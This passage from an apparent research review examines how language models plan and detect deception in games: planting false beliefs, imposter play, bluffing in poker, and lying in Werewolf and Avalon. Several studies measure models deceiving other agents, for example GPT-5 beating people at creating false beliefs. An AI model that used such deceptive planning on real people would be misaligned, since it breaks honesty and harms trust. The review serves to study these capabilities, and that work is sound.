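The strongest models of late 2026 could probably draw legal routes in these nine apartments, but it is still unknown whether they would take a detour in order to deceive. The thief needs a reason to reject the shortest path, so being able to solve a maze isn't enough.

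### Judging who left the crumbs

For the second experiment, Teo and colleagues recruited another 100 people as detectives. Each looked at 27 pictures of crumbs in a kitchen and moved a slider between "definitely agent A" and "definitely agent B", scored from −50 to 50. The researchers told half of the detectives that the suspects had wanted to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. These detectives' answers were about 10 points closer to the midpoint than the others', as the recursive model predicts.

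The table compares several predictions with the average human answer to each picture. The typical error is in slider points.

| Prediction | Trusting detectives: correlation | Trusting detectives: typical error | Suspicious detectives: correlation | Suspicious detectives: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 0.97 | 12.5 | 0.93 | 11.8 |
| Distances only | 0.95 | 10.6 | 0.95 | 6.9 |
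| Random routes | 0.94 | 12.2 | 0.94 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 21.4 | 0.83 | 14.4 |
| Routes people drew in the first experiment | 0.78 | 25.4 | 0.56 | 26.4 |

The "distances only" rule uses only four distances, from each suspect to the fridge and to the crumbs. Teo and colleagues fitted it to these same answers, so some of its success comes from the fitting. The random-route prediction also beat GPT-4o in both conditions, and it has no fitted parameters. It assumes that suspects wander without purpose, so it involves no reasoning about deception.

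People may have used a similarly simple rule, such as blaming whoever lives nearer to the crumbs. They were less confident when they expected deception, which could reflect recursive reasoning or a general distrust of the evidence. The human data are therefore much stronger evidence that thieves plan recursively than that detectives reason recursively.

GPT-4o gave a usable number in only 47 percent of its attempts, and its agreement with people was moderate. That agreement doesn't measure how well the model can identify a thief. Teo and colleagues chose the crumb locations to produce a wide range of predicted answers, so there was no real thief to identify. A model that reasoned better than people would have matched them less well.

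Current models may not match people much more closely on tasks like this. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 with people in 258 psychology experiments. In experiments with pictures, the best model reached an average R² (the squared correlation with people's answers) of 0.58, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human data. GPT-4o's correlations with the detectives correspond to an R² of 0.61 and 0.69. The experiments differ, so these figures don't rank the models, and crumbs near somebody's door may be an easy cue for models and people to agree on. *CogGym* also found that newer and larger models resemble people more, although this resemblance improves much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

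### Planting a belief by moving things

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive planning in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The player receives a list of beliefs to create in other characters through actions, without talking. The player can send characters and objects to different rooms, put objects in containers, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge. The characters go wherever the player sends them and believe only what they have seen.

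In one practice task, the player must make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The player can put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her out of the room, and then move it to the cabinet. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making one character wrong about what another thinks.

Slater and colleagues created 600 tasks by placing each of 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Of these tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people recruited through Prolific did 15 each, so each task had one human attempt. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs had already formed. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, except in the last column, which shows the percentage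 of stories for which the model answered every question correctly.

| Player | Goals with only true beliefs (%) | Goals with false beliefs (%) | Questions about false-belief stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89 | 55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

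GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group, and its entire lead came from creating false beliefs. In Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues' forecasting experiment, however, it struggled to predict which players would defect. The results are compatible because creating a false belief in a character who follows known rules is a different task from working out whether a real person means what they say.

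The scores on true beliefs are less informative. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, did as well as people on the true-belief goals but almost never managed to create a false belief. Everyone starts in the same room and sees whatever happens there, so a player can probably meet many of these goals without considering who has seen what.

How well a model answered questions about beliefs also did not reliably predict how well it could create them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but completed only a third of the corresponding tasks. GPT-5's two scores were similar overall, but it completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. The two Haiku models came last on both the questions and the tasks, but the order of the other four on the questions was the reverse of their order on the tasks. This is further evidence that a model can have the right information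 about another player without using it to choose a move, as when GPT-4 predicted that its partner would alternate but failed to coordinate with them.

Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety. The gap was only 8 percentage points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people, so the result is weak reassurance about that model.

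They also report that GPT-5 was less consistent than people across the five settings. On the false-belief tasks, its success rate varied by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) and people's by about 2. With 88 of these tasks per setting, chance alone could produce that much variation in either, so these results are weak evidence of a difference. The true-belief tasks give stronger evidence, as GPT-5's rate varied by about 10 points and people's by about 4.

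The human baseline is modest. The participants had one attempt at each task, were paid by the hour, and had passed only two easy practice tasks. The models worked in text, but the participants used a click-and-drag picture because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text. Slater and colleagues warn that experts, or people with a real reason to deceive someone, might do better.

The characters are also easier to fool than people because they never refuse an instruction or wonder why somebody sent them out of the room. GPT-5 could therefore succeed by tracking who had seen what, without considering whether its behavior looked suspicious. In *Leave a trace*, by contrast, the thief has to judge how an observer will interpret ambiguous evidence. GPT-5's success shows that it can plan a sequence of actions that leaves someone with a false belief, but not that it can fool a wary person.

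### Deceptive movement in virtual worlds

Two studies from August 2026 put vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, into three-dimensional worlds where they could mislead others through their movements. Neither study had human players, so the studies provide evidence about how the models deceive each other but don't measure how closely this resembles human deception.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the six crewmates without being noticed. The crewmates do small jobs and hold meetings where they can vote out a suspect. An imposter can pretend to do a job, follow a victim until nobody else is nearby, or run away after a killing. Humans contributed to the data only by labeling it. Two of the researchers marked the deceptive acts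 in 48 game logs, and a language model labeled the rest.

When the imposters had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games because they couldn't keep track of where the others were. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave all players a map showing everyone's last known position in the main experiments. Without it, a failure to handle space would have looked like a failure to deceive, as with GPT-4o's illegal routes.

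Twelve models played 1,152 matches. Gemini 3 Flash won 71 percent of its games as an imposter, and the two weakest models won 37 percent. Ahn and colleagues examined the three best and three worst imposters. The best pretended to do a job 12.6 times per game and the worst 1.9 times. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from six models.

In a separate set of 192 games, killing when no witness was around was the act most closely associated with winning (a correlation of 0.43). But imposters win partly by killing enough crewmates, so this correlation reflects effective play as well as deception. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't fully separate the two. Models that were good imposters also tended to be good crewmates, which again suggests general skill at the game.

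*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses a simpler test. One agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and must use movement, gaze, facial expression and speech to lead a partner either to that box or to the empty one. Most of the 11 vision-language models didn't send clear signals. InternVL 3.5 14B did, especially when helping, but its partner's choice of box had almost no relation to those signals.

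A deception can fail in this setup because the partner isn't paying attention, no matter how well the deceiver plans. A human partner would remove this ambiguity about why a deception failed, and Yan and colleagues name the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. They also tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about models like GPT-5.

### Predicting where people will go

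Researchers have also asked language models to predict a person's next route from their earlier ones. Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024) ran an early test in *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, with 400 people who each played 40 rounds in the same 10-by-10 grid. The grid had four targets with different values, each step carried a small penalty, and players had up to 31 steps to reach a target. In the complex grids, the most valuable target was much farther away than a less valuable one. About half of the players saw the whole grid, and the others saw only the cell they were in.

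Nguyen and colleagues gave two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, a player's routes so far and had them predict the next one. They compared the two with an instance-based learning model, which estimates the value of a move from the outcomes of similar past moves. The table shows how often each model predicted the target the player reached.

| Condition | Llama 3 70B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Instance-based model (%) |
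|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid visible, simple | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| Whole grid visible, complex | 52 | 59 | 56 |
| One cell visible, simple | 65 | 66 | 61 |
| One cell visible, complex | 54 | 60 | 38 |

Mistral was at least as accurate as the much larger Llama model in every condition, and its predicted routes were the closest to people's. The instance-based model was the most accurate during the first ten rounds, when there was little history to learn from, but the language models then caught up. The language models had the advantage of written instructions for the game, while the instance-based model learned only from the routes.

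These figures are hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues compared only the three models in the table, without a simpler baseline. Someone who has found a good target will often go back to it, so predicting that each player would repeat their last destination might also have worked well.

Small models still did poorly at this kind of prediction a year later. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.34 when predicting several steps of human play in another grid world. The players in Nguyen and colleagues' grids gained nothing by hiding where they were going, so a forecaster who has learned a person's habits from such routes may be badly wrong once that person has a reason to take a different route.

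## Repeated play and play against people

A player who meets the same opponent many times can learn that opponent's habits. Rock-paper-scissors tests this skill almost in isolation. Someone who picks moves at random wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, so a player can reliably win more often only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. This requires an opponent model, an internal record or theory of how the other player chooses.

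*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people whose games Brockbank and Vul had recorded earlier. Each game was 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple program, or bot. A win earned 3 points and a defeat lost 1. Seven of the 15 bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, and played whatever would beat it.

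In November and December 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot. The table shows how often they beat the bots with fixed rules.

| What the bot's next move depends on | People and GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last move or the player's (4 bots) | Well above chance | Higher than people |
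| Its own last move and the last result (2 bots) | About chance | Above chance |
| Its own last two moves and the last result (1 bot) | About chance | About chance |

People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the rounds against the two hardest adaptive bots, so the bots were exploiting their opponents' habits. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won slightly more than a third.

Much of the stronger models' lead over people came from learning faster, since people's win rate eventually reached about the same level. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it handles long histories badly. Models had improved quickly. When Fan and colleagues ran a similar ten-round game with older models, GPT-4 did worse than people and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play.

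The models and people played under slightly different conditions. Before every move, the models received a written list of all the earlier rounds, while people saw the moves at the end of each round and had to remember them. But people knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, while the models' instructions mentioned only an opponent. All the researchers worked at Google during the study, but GPT 5.1 also won more often than people did, so the main result doesn't depend on Google's own models.

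### Programs that predict each player

Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving code. The search began with a program that gives each move a one-third chance. Given some of the earlier programs and their scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated changes to one of them. AlphaEvolve fitted the new program's numerical settings to half of the games, tested its predictions on the other half, and scored how simple the code was. The best programs became the starting points for further changes.

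For each player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest AlphaEvolve program that predicted almost as well as the best one. On games left out of the search, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for blind guessing. AlphaEvolve's best programs beat a learning model from behavioral economics for every player and did at least as well as a neural network. The program for people predicted the language models less accurately than the models' own programs did, and those programs predicted people less accurately than the program for people did.

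All of these programs have one part that stores how well each move has scored and another, the opponent model, that forecasts the opponent's next move from its earlier ones. The size of the opponent model differs between players. Suppose an opponent keeps repeating the sequence rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. After it has played rock twice, its next move is paper.

| What the record contains | Whose program keeps it | Forecast after rock, rock | Best reply | Average points per round |
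|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays each move | People, GPT OSS 120B | 33% for each move | Any move | 0.67 |
| What the opponent plays after each move | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Rock 50%, paper 50% | Paper | 1.5 |
| What the opponent plays after each pair of moves | GPT 5.1 | Paper 100% | Scissors | 3.0 |

A player with the middle record knows that rock leads to either rock or paper, but can't tell which. Paper is the best reply because it beats rock and ties with paper. Only a player with the longest record can see the whole pattern.

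Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to these larger records, but that may not be the whole explanation. The two bots that only the stronger models beat choose their next move according to whether they won, lost or tied, and a record of the bot's moves alone doesn't contain that information. The other part of the program does, because it has a table of how well each move did after every combination of the two players' last moves. The program for people has a table of the same size.

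In that table, the program for people updates only the move the player made, while the programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 update all three moves. After losing with rock against paper, for example, they also credit scissors with the 3 points it would have earned. Updating three moves per round instead of one could explain much of the models' speed.

The programs are only candidate explanations. Wang and colleagues fitted one program to all the people together, so it describes an average player and may miss individuals who track longer sequences. A program can also predict a language model's moves without resembling what happens inside the model. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, two versions of Qwen 2.5 chose almost identically, but after the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves, an internal signal for the payoffs helped predict the choice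 in only one version. That paper covers one-shot games, so it doesn't test these programs.

### Opponents that reason about the player

A player can learn a bot's fixed rule without considering what the bot expects. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, a preprint from August 2026, covers opponents that reason about the player. It compares 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate session of one of four models. The researchers ran the model sessions between August and October 2025.

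In one task, the Inspection Game, each person or model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how the employee would react to the employer's past choices. In some sessions, the model had to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Player | Average payoff per round (scale of 0 to 1) | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
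|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Below chance |

Of the three models prompted to predict their opponent's move first, only GPT-4.1 predicted well. Without this step, DeepSeek shirked in 99 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95 percent, so the employer could exploit them by always inspecting. People shirked in 66 percent of rounds, and DeepSeek shirked in 60 percent when it predicted first. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, but acting on them probably made it much harder to exploit. Higher earnings after a prompt to predict are therefore weak evidence that a model understands its opponent.

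The other task was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three programs. Only GPT-5's earnings rose as the programs reasoned more deeply; people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. Predicting first did not significantly change DeepSeek's average earnings in this game.

The researchers also estimated the level of reasoning behind each player's moves. The best level was one above the program's. GPT-5's moves fit that level against all three programs, while people's moves clearly fit it only against the level-0 program.

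Wang and colleagues' programs, however, treat every player, including GPT 5.1, as level 1, because none allows for an opponent who is modeling the player. The two results may be compatible, since a level-2 program's moves still depend on recent rounds, and a player who tracks sequences well might beat it without reasoning about its beliefs. The estimated level also depends on which explanations the researchers compare.

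GPT-5 had advantages here too. The models received a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. People had no such record and had only three seconds to choose each move in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers acknowledge that giving people the same record would strengthen the comparison.

Strategies also varied much more between people than between sessions of the same model. Three of the four models ran at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, which probably exaggerates the difference.

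### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes badly despite predicting its partner's choices. Each player in this game chooses football or ballet. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose ballet, GPT-4 gets 7 and its partner gets 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often take turns choosing each other's preferred option, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between football and ballet for ten rounds.

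GPT-4 chose football every time, so it matched its alternating partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85. When asked to predict its partner's choices, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when it was only observing the game. When it had to predict before choosing, it began to alternate in round 5.

The same stubbornness raised GPT-4's score in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this version, two cooperators earned 8 points each and two defectors earned 5 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, for 90 points. Cooperating in every round would have earned it 72.

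That program never retaliated, though, whereas many people would. GPT-4 defected in every round even when the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect only once, so misreading its partner doesn't explain the defection. The model started cooperating again after they told it that its partner could make mistakes.

Next, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against either ordinary GPT-4 or a version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change. People were also more likely to believe the predicting version was human. Because no one played against another person, the experiment shows that GPT-4 became a better partner, but not how closely its play resembled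 a person's.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for a similar gap inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT OSS 20B. The models played repeated games with two options against an opponent who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates those probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it chooses. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. In about 95 percent of games, the models would have earned more by always choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate.

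That percentage can exaggerate the gap, because a player who picks the better option 90 percent of the time still earns less than one who always picks it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play got only 34 percent of the way from random choice to the best possible result, and the probe's estimate was accurate enough to recover 96 percent of the remainder. Llama fell short partly because it favored whichever option was labeled A.

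It is less certain that the models had worked out the opponent's strategy. A predictor trained only on the moves listed in the prompt was nearly as accurate as the probe, so the probe may have been reading a stored record of those moves. Even if so, the models had information that could have improved their play and didn't use it. The probe could most easily recover the opponent's moves from the first and latest rounds, and the models' internal estimates responded less to new evidence as a game went on. Something similar may explain GPT OSS 120B's decline in rock-paper-scissors, although those games were much longer.

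The gap is smaller in newer models. Sobotka and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model from 2026, the gap largely disappeared in games with two options but returned in games with three.

Giving a model information about its opponent doesn't always help. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt, the open models changed their choices but didn't consistently earn more. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), however, models playing newly generated card games earned about 0.7 chips more per game when they could see the opposing program's full strategy.

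### The repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2025 models

Most later models are more forgiving than GPT-4. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times and called the options L and R so that the wording wouldn't reveal which game it was. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

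| Model | First round (%) | After both cooperated (%) | After only the partner defected (%) | After only the model defected (%) | After both defected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, also always cooperated in the first round. After rounds in which only it had defected, it cooperated 54 percent of the time, a rate between Gemini's and Claude's.

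All five models keep cooperating with a partner who cooperates, so the differences between them matter mainly after someone defects. If two copies of GPT-4o played each other and one defected by accident, they would never cooperate again. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns exploiting each other, because the one that had just been exploited would defect while the other returned to cooperating. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would usually both defect for a while. After each round of mutual defection, they would have about an 18 percent chance (0.42 × 0.42) of both cooperating, and once they did, they would keep cooperating.

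Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds. The models always cooperated when they knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds. When they knew it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round, but the others cooperated throughout, even though defecting in a known last round always earns more.

Cooperation is less worthwhile when the game is more likely to end after each round, because players have less future cooperation to lose by defecting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as the chance of ending rose from 1 to 50 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change how much they cooperated.

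When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defecting almost every time. Telling them to try to get more points than the other agent had the same effect on four of them. The cooperation rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. The study had no human players, so its results don't show which of these strategies is the most humanlike.

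### People change their play against models

People's choices also depend on whether they think they are playing a person or a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest for £3, with a target of two thirds of the average. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

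The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, was 4.2 percent against other students and 15.3 percent against the models. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, although all three players would also have shared it by choosing any other number together.

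These students expected too much of their opponents. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both had guessed 50. If the student's guess is x, the target is

(2/3) × (50 + 50 + x)/3 ≈ 22.2 + 0.22x.

Any guess below 50 is closer to this target than 50 is. A student could therefore win the whole prize with either 0 or 49, so reasoning all the way to equilibrium gave no advantage.

The order of the tasks weakens the evidence. All the students played against people first, so they may have guessed lower against the models partly because they had spent more time thinking about the game by then. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was also the first task of all. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 still rise from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but that increase is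 not quite significant either.

The experiment also took place in April 2024, and people who have since used much stronger models may have different expectations. If people adjust to the opponent they think they face, researchers can't treat human baselines as interchangeable. The people who played the Inspection Game believed their employer was a real person, whereas those in Wang and colleagues' data knew they were playing bots.

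## Bluffing and lying in games with hidden information

In rock-paper-scissors, both players see every past move, but poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see. A large bet may come from a strong hand or a bluff, and an opponent who folds may never find out which. A player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet.

### How often to bluff

Suppose Maya and Leo have 100 chips in the pot and one decision left each. A quarter of the time, Maya holds a hand that is certain to win, and the rest of the time she holds one that is certain to lose. Leo can't tell which. Maya can give up the pot or bet 100 chips. If she bets, Leo can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding 100 chips, and then the better hand wins everything.

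Let b be the share of Maya's bets that are bluffs. Calling wins Leo 200 chips if she is bluffing and costs him 100 if she isn't, so he breaks even by calling when

200b − 100(1 − b) = 0, or b = 1/3.

Let c be the probability that Leo calls. A bluff wins Maya 100 chips if he folds and costs her 100 if he calls, so she breaks even by bluffing when

100(1 − c) − 100c = 0, or c = 1/2.

At these rates, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives formulas for other cases. If the pot is K times the bet, the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K). A player who has a strong hand with probability P should bluff with a weak hand with probability

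[1/(1 + K)] × [P/(1 − P)].

Here K is 1 and P is 1/4, so Maya should bluff with one in six of her weak hands. In 100 hands, she would on average bluff 12.5 times and bet on 25 strong hands. The table shows her average winnings per hand if she bluffs more or less often.

| Bluffs per 100 hands | Bluffs as a share of bets (%) | Winnings if Leo always folds | Winnings if Leo always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
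| 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 12.5 | 33 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 100 | −25 |

If Leo knows how often Maya bluffs, he will choose the response that leaves her with less. She then wins 25 chips per hand if she never bluffs and 37.5 if she bluffs at the equilibrium rate. At that rate her bluffs only break even, so the extra 12.5 chips come from her strong hands, which Leo now sometimes calls.

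Maya also wins just 25 chips if half of her bets are bluffs. A player who bluffs too little can therefore do as badly against a good opponent as one who bluffs too much. If most people in some group bluff too little, a model that bluffs too much could match their results while playing very differently. To detect the difference, researchers would have to compare the model's bets with the bets those people made.

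Players can also miss the optimum by thinking about one hand at a time. When Leo calls half the time, bluffing and giving up both earn Maya nothing on average, so she has no reason, looking at one weak hand alone, to bluff exactly one time in six. She can see the reason only when she considers all the hands she could be betting with, which poker players call her range. She doesn't have to choose at random, since she could always bluff with a particular sixth of her weak hands and Leo couldn't see which. But if she bluffs with all of them or none, Leo can easily exploit the pattern.

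Experience affects how close people's play is to equilibrium. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) compared novices with experienced online players in a simplified version of the poker game Texas Hold'em. The experts' initial rates of betting and calling were closer to equilibrium, so a model that plays near equilibrium could resemble an expert but represent novices poorly.

### Thinking about one hand at a time

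Recent language models make the second kind of mistake. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) compares their play with that of GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Older models such as GPT-4 sometimes misread their own cards. Reasoning models have clearly improved, but even GPT-5.3, on a very high reasoning setting, raised and folded at the wrong rates. The models seemed to look for the best action with the cards they held and to ignore the range of hands each player might have. Their choices were also nearly deterministic, which probably makes them easy to exploit.

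Models may have picked this up from people. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers fine-tuned an open Qwen model on posts from Two Plus Two, a poker forum. The model used terms such as "range" and "pot odds" fluently, but when a decision called for a mixture of actions, it often produced an explanation based on a single hand and relied too much on how strong that hand looked. Forum posts show how people explain their play, and many players may well explain it one hand at a time.

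Models can also trust other players too much. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands, until someone challenges a bid. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models chose their bids by calculating probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, treating each bid as good evidence of what the bidder held. This resembles the excess trust that Zhang and colleagues found when models forecast whether students would keep their promises.

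*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) attributes language models' poor play to factual errors, reliance on rules of thumb, and a mismatch between their reasoning and their actions. Written advice may help with some of these problems. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played at an expert level, without further training, when given a library of poker advice to consult. Expert advice would presumably move a model toward expert play, though, which isn't what a researcher simulating ordinary players would want.

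### Measuring bluffs and reads

The largest poker comparison, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), had ten models and no humans play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. It dealt each sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The table shows five of the models. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands played voluntarily (%) | Folded to an opening raise (%) | Reraised (%) |
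|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 96 | 8 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 92 | 13 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 83 | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55 | 44 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90 | 21 | 18 |

All the models were instructed to follow game theory by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent, but they played very differently. The best and worst models both played about 90 percent of their hands or more, so style alone doesn't explain the results. We can't tell from the table how often the models bluffed, because a player may raise with strong or weak cards.

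*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored bluffing separately. It gave credit for betting weak hands intentionally, in suitable situations and successfully, and used another language model to judge intent. Among seven models, Grok 4 scored highest for bluffing (0.83 out of 1) and for reading opponents (0.46), but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips as Grok 4. The competition lasted only 1,000 hands, so luck may have influenced the chip counts. The study left a human baseline to future work.

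A bluff is more sophisticated when the player makes it because they expect a particular opponent to fold. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, looked for such bluffs in games between three copies of Claude Sonnet, with 100 hands per session. Only some agents could keep notes on their opponents. Simple bluffs occurred in 14 to 25 percent of hands in every condition. Bluffs based on what an agent had inferred about its opponent occurred in 12 to 18 percent of hands when the agents kept notes and in none when they didn't.

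That sharp divide may partly reflect the method. Lin and Hou judged the agents' understanding of each other from their written notes, but didn't let the other agents write any. Only 55 percent of the 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes matched how the opponent deviated from the table average, which is not significantly better than chance. But more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who deviated more (a correlation of 0.36). With three copies of one model at the table, there may have been few differences to notice.

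These bluffing rates can't be compared with the one-third in Maya's game because Lin and Hou counted the share of hands in which anyone bluffed, not the share of bets that were bluffs. Their study also had no human players. No published study appears to compare models' bluffing rates with people's in the same situations.

### Games with secret roles

Poker players can bluff without speaking, but players of Werewolf, which is nearly the same game as Mafia, have to lie in conversation. In the version used by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and know each other's identity. Each night they kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. Among the other six players, the seer can investigate one player each night and the doctor can protect one.

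Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,000 games and estimated how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions as both werewolves and villagers. Gemini 3 Pro had lost chips at poker, so skill in one game with hidden information is weak evidence of skill in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their team when they played the seer. The seer has true information to share, and these models may have struggled to share it without looking suspicious.

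*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study called WOLF, in which language models playing as werewolves made deceptive statements in 31 percent of their turns. The other players judged correctly whether a statement was deceptive about 52 percent of the time. WOLF relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest, which is a weaker standard than checking their statements against the facts of the game. Because the models were lying to other models, the results show that models can lie often without being caught, but they don't show that models lie the way people do.

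### People as the liars in Avalon

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues had people play the liars in Avalon, a game in which a Good team tries to complete quests and an Evil team tries to sabotage them. In each of up to five rounds, the six players discuss and vote on which of them should go on the quest. Those chosen then secretly vote for the quest to succeed or fail, and a single vote for failure makes it fail. The two Evil players know which team everyone is on, while the four Good players have to work it out. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones.

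Some of the reasoning is simple logic. Suppose there are five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob go on the first quest, Carol and Dave go on the second, and both quests fail. Each pair must include an Evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters got this wrong. In the answer that Rahimirad and colleagues quote, every player has a 50 percent chance of being Evil.

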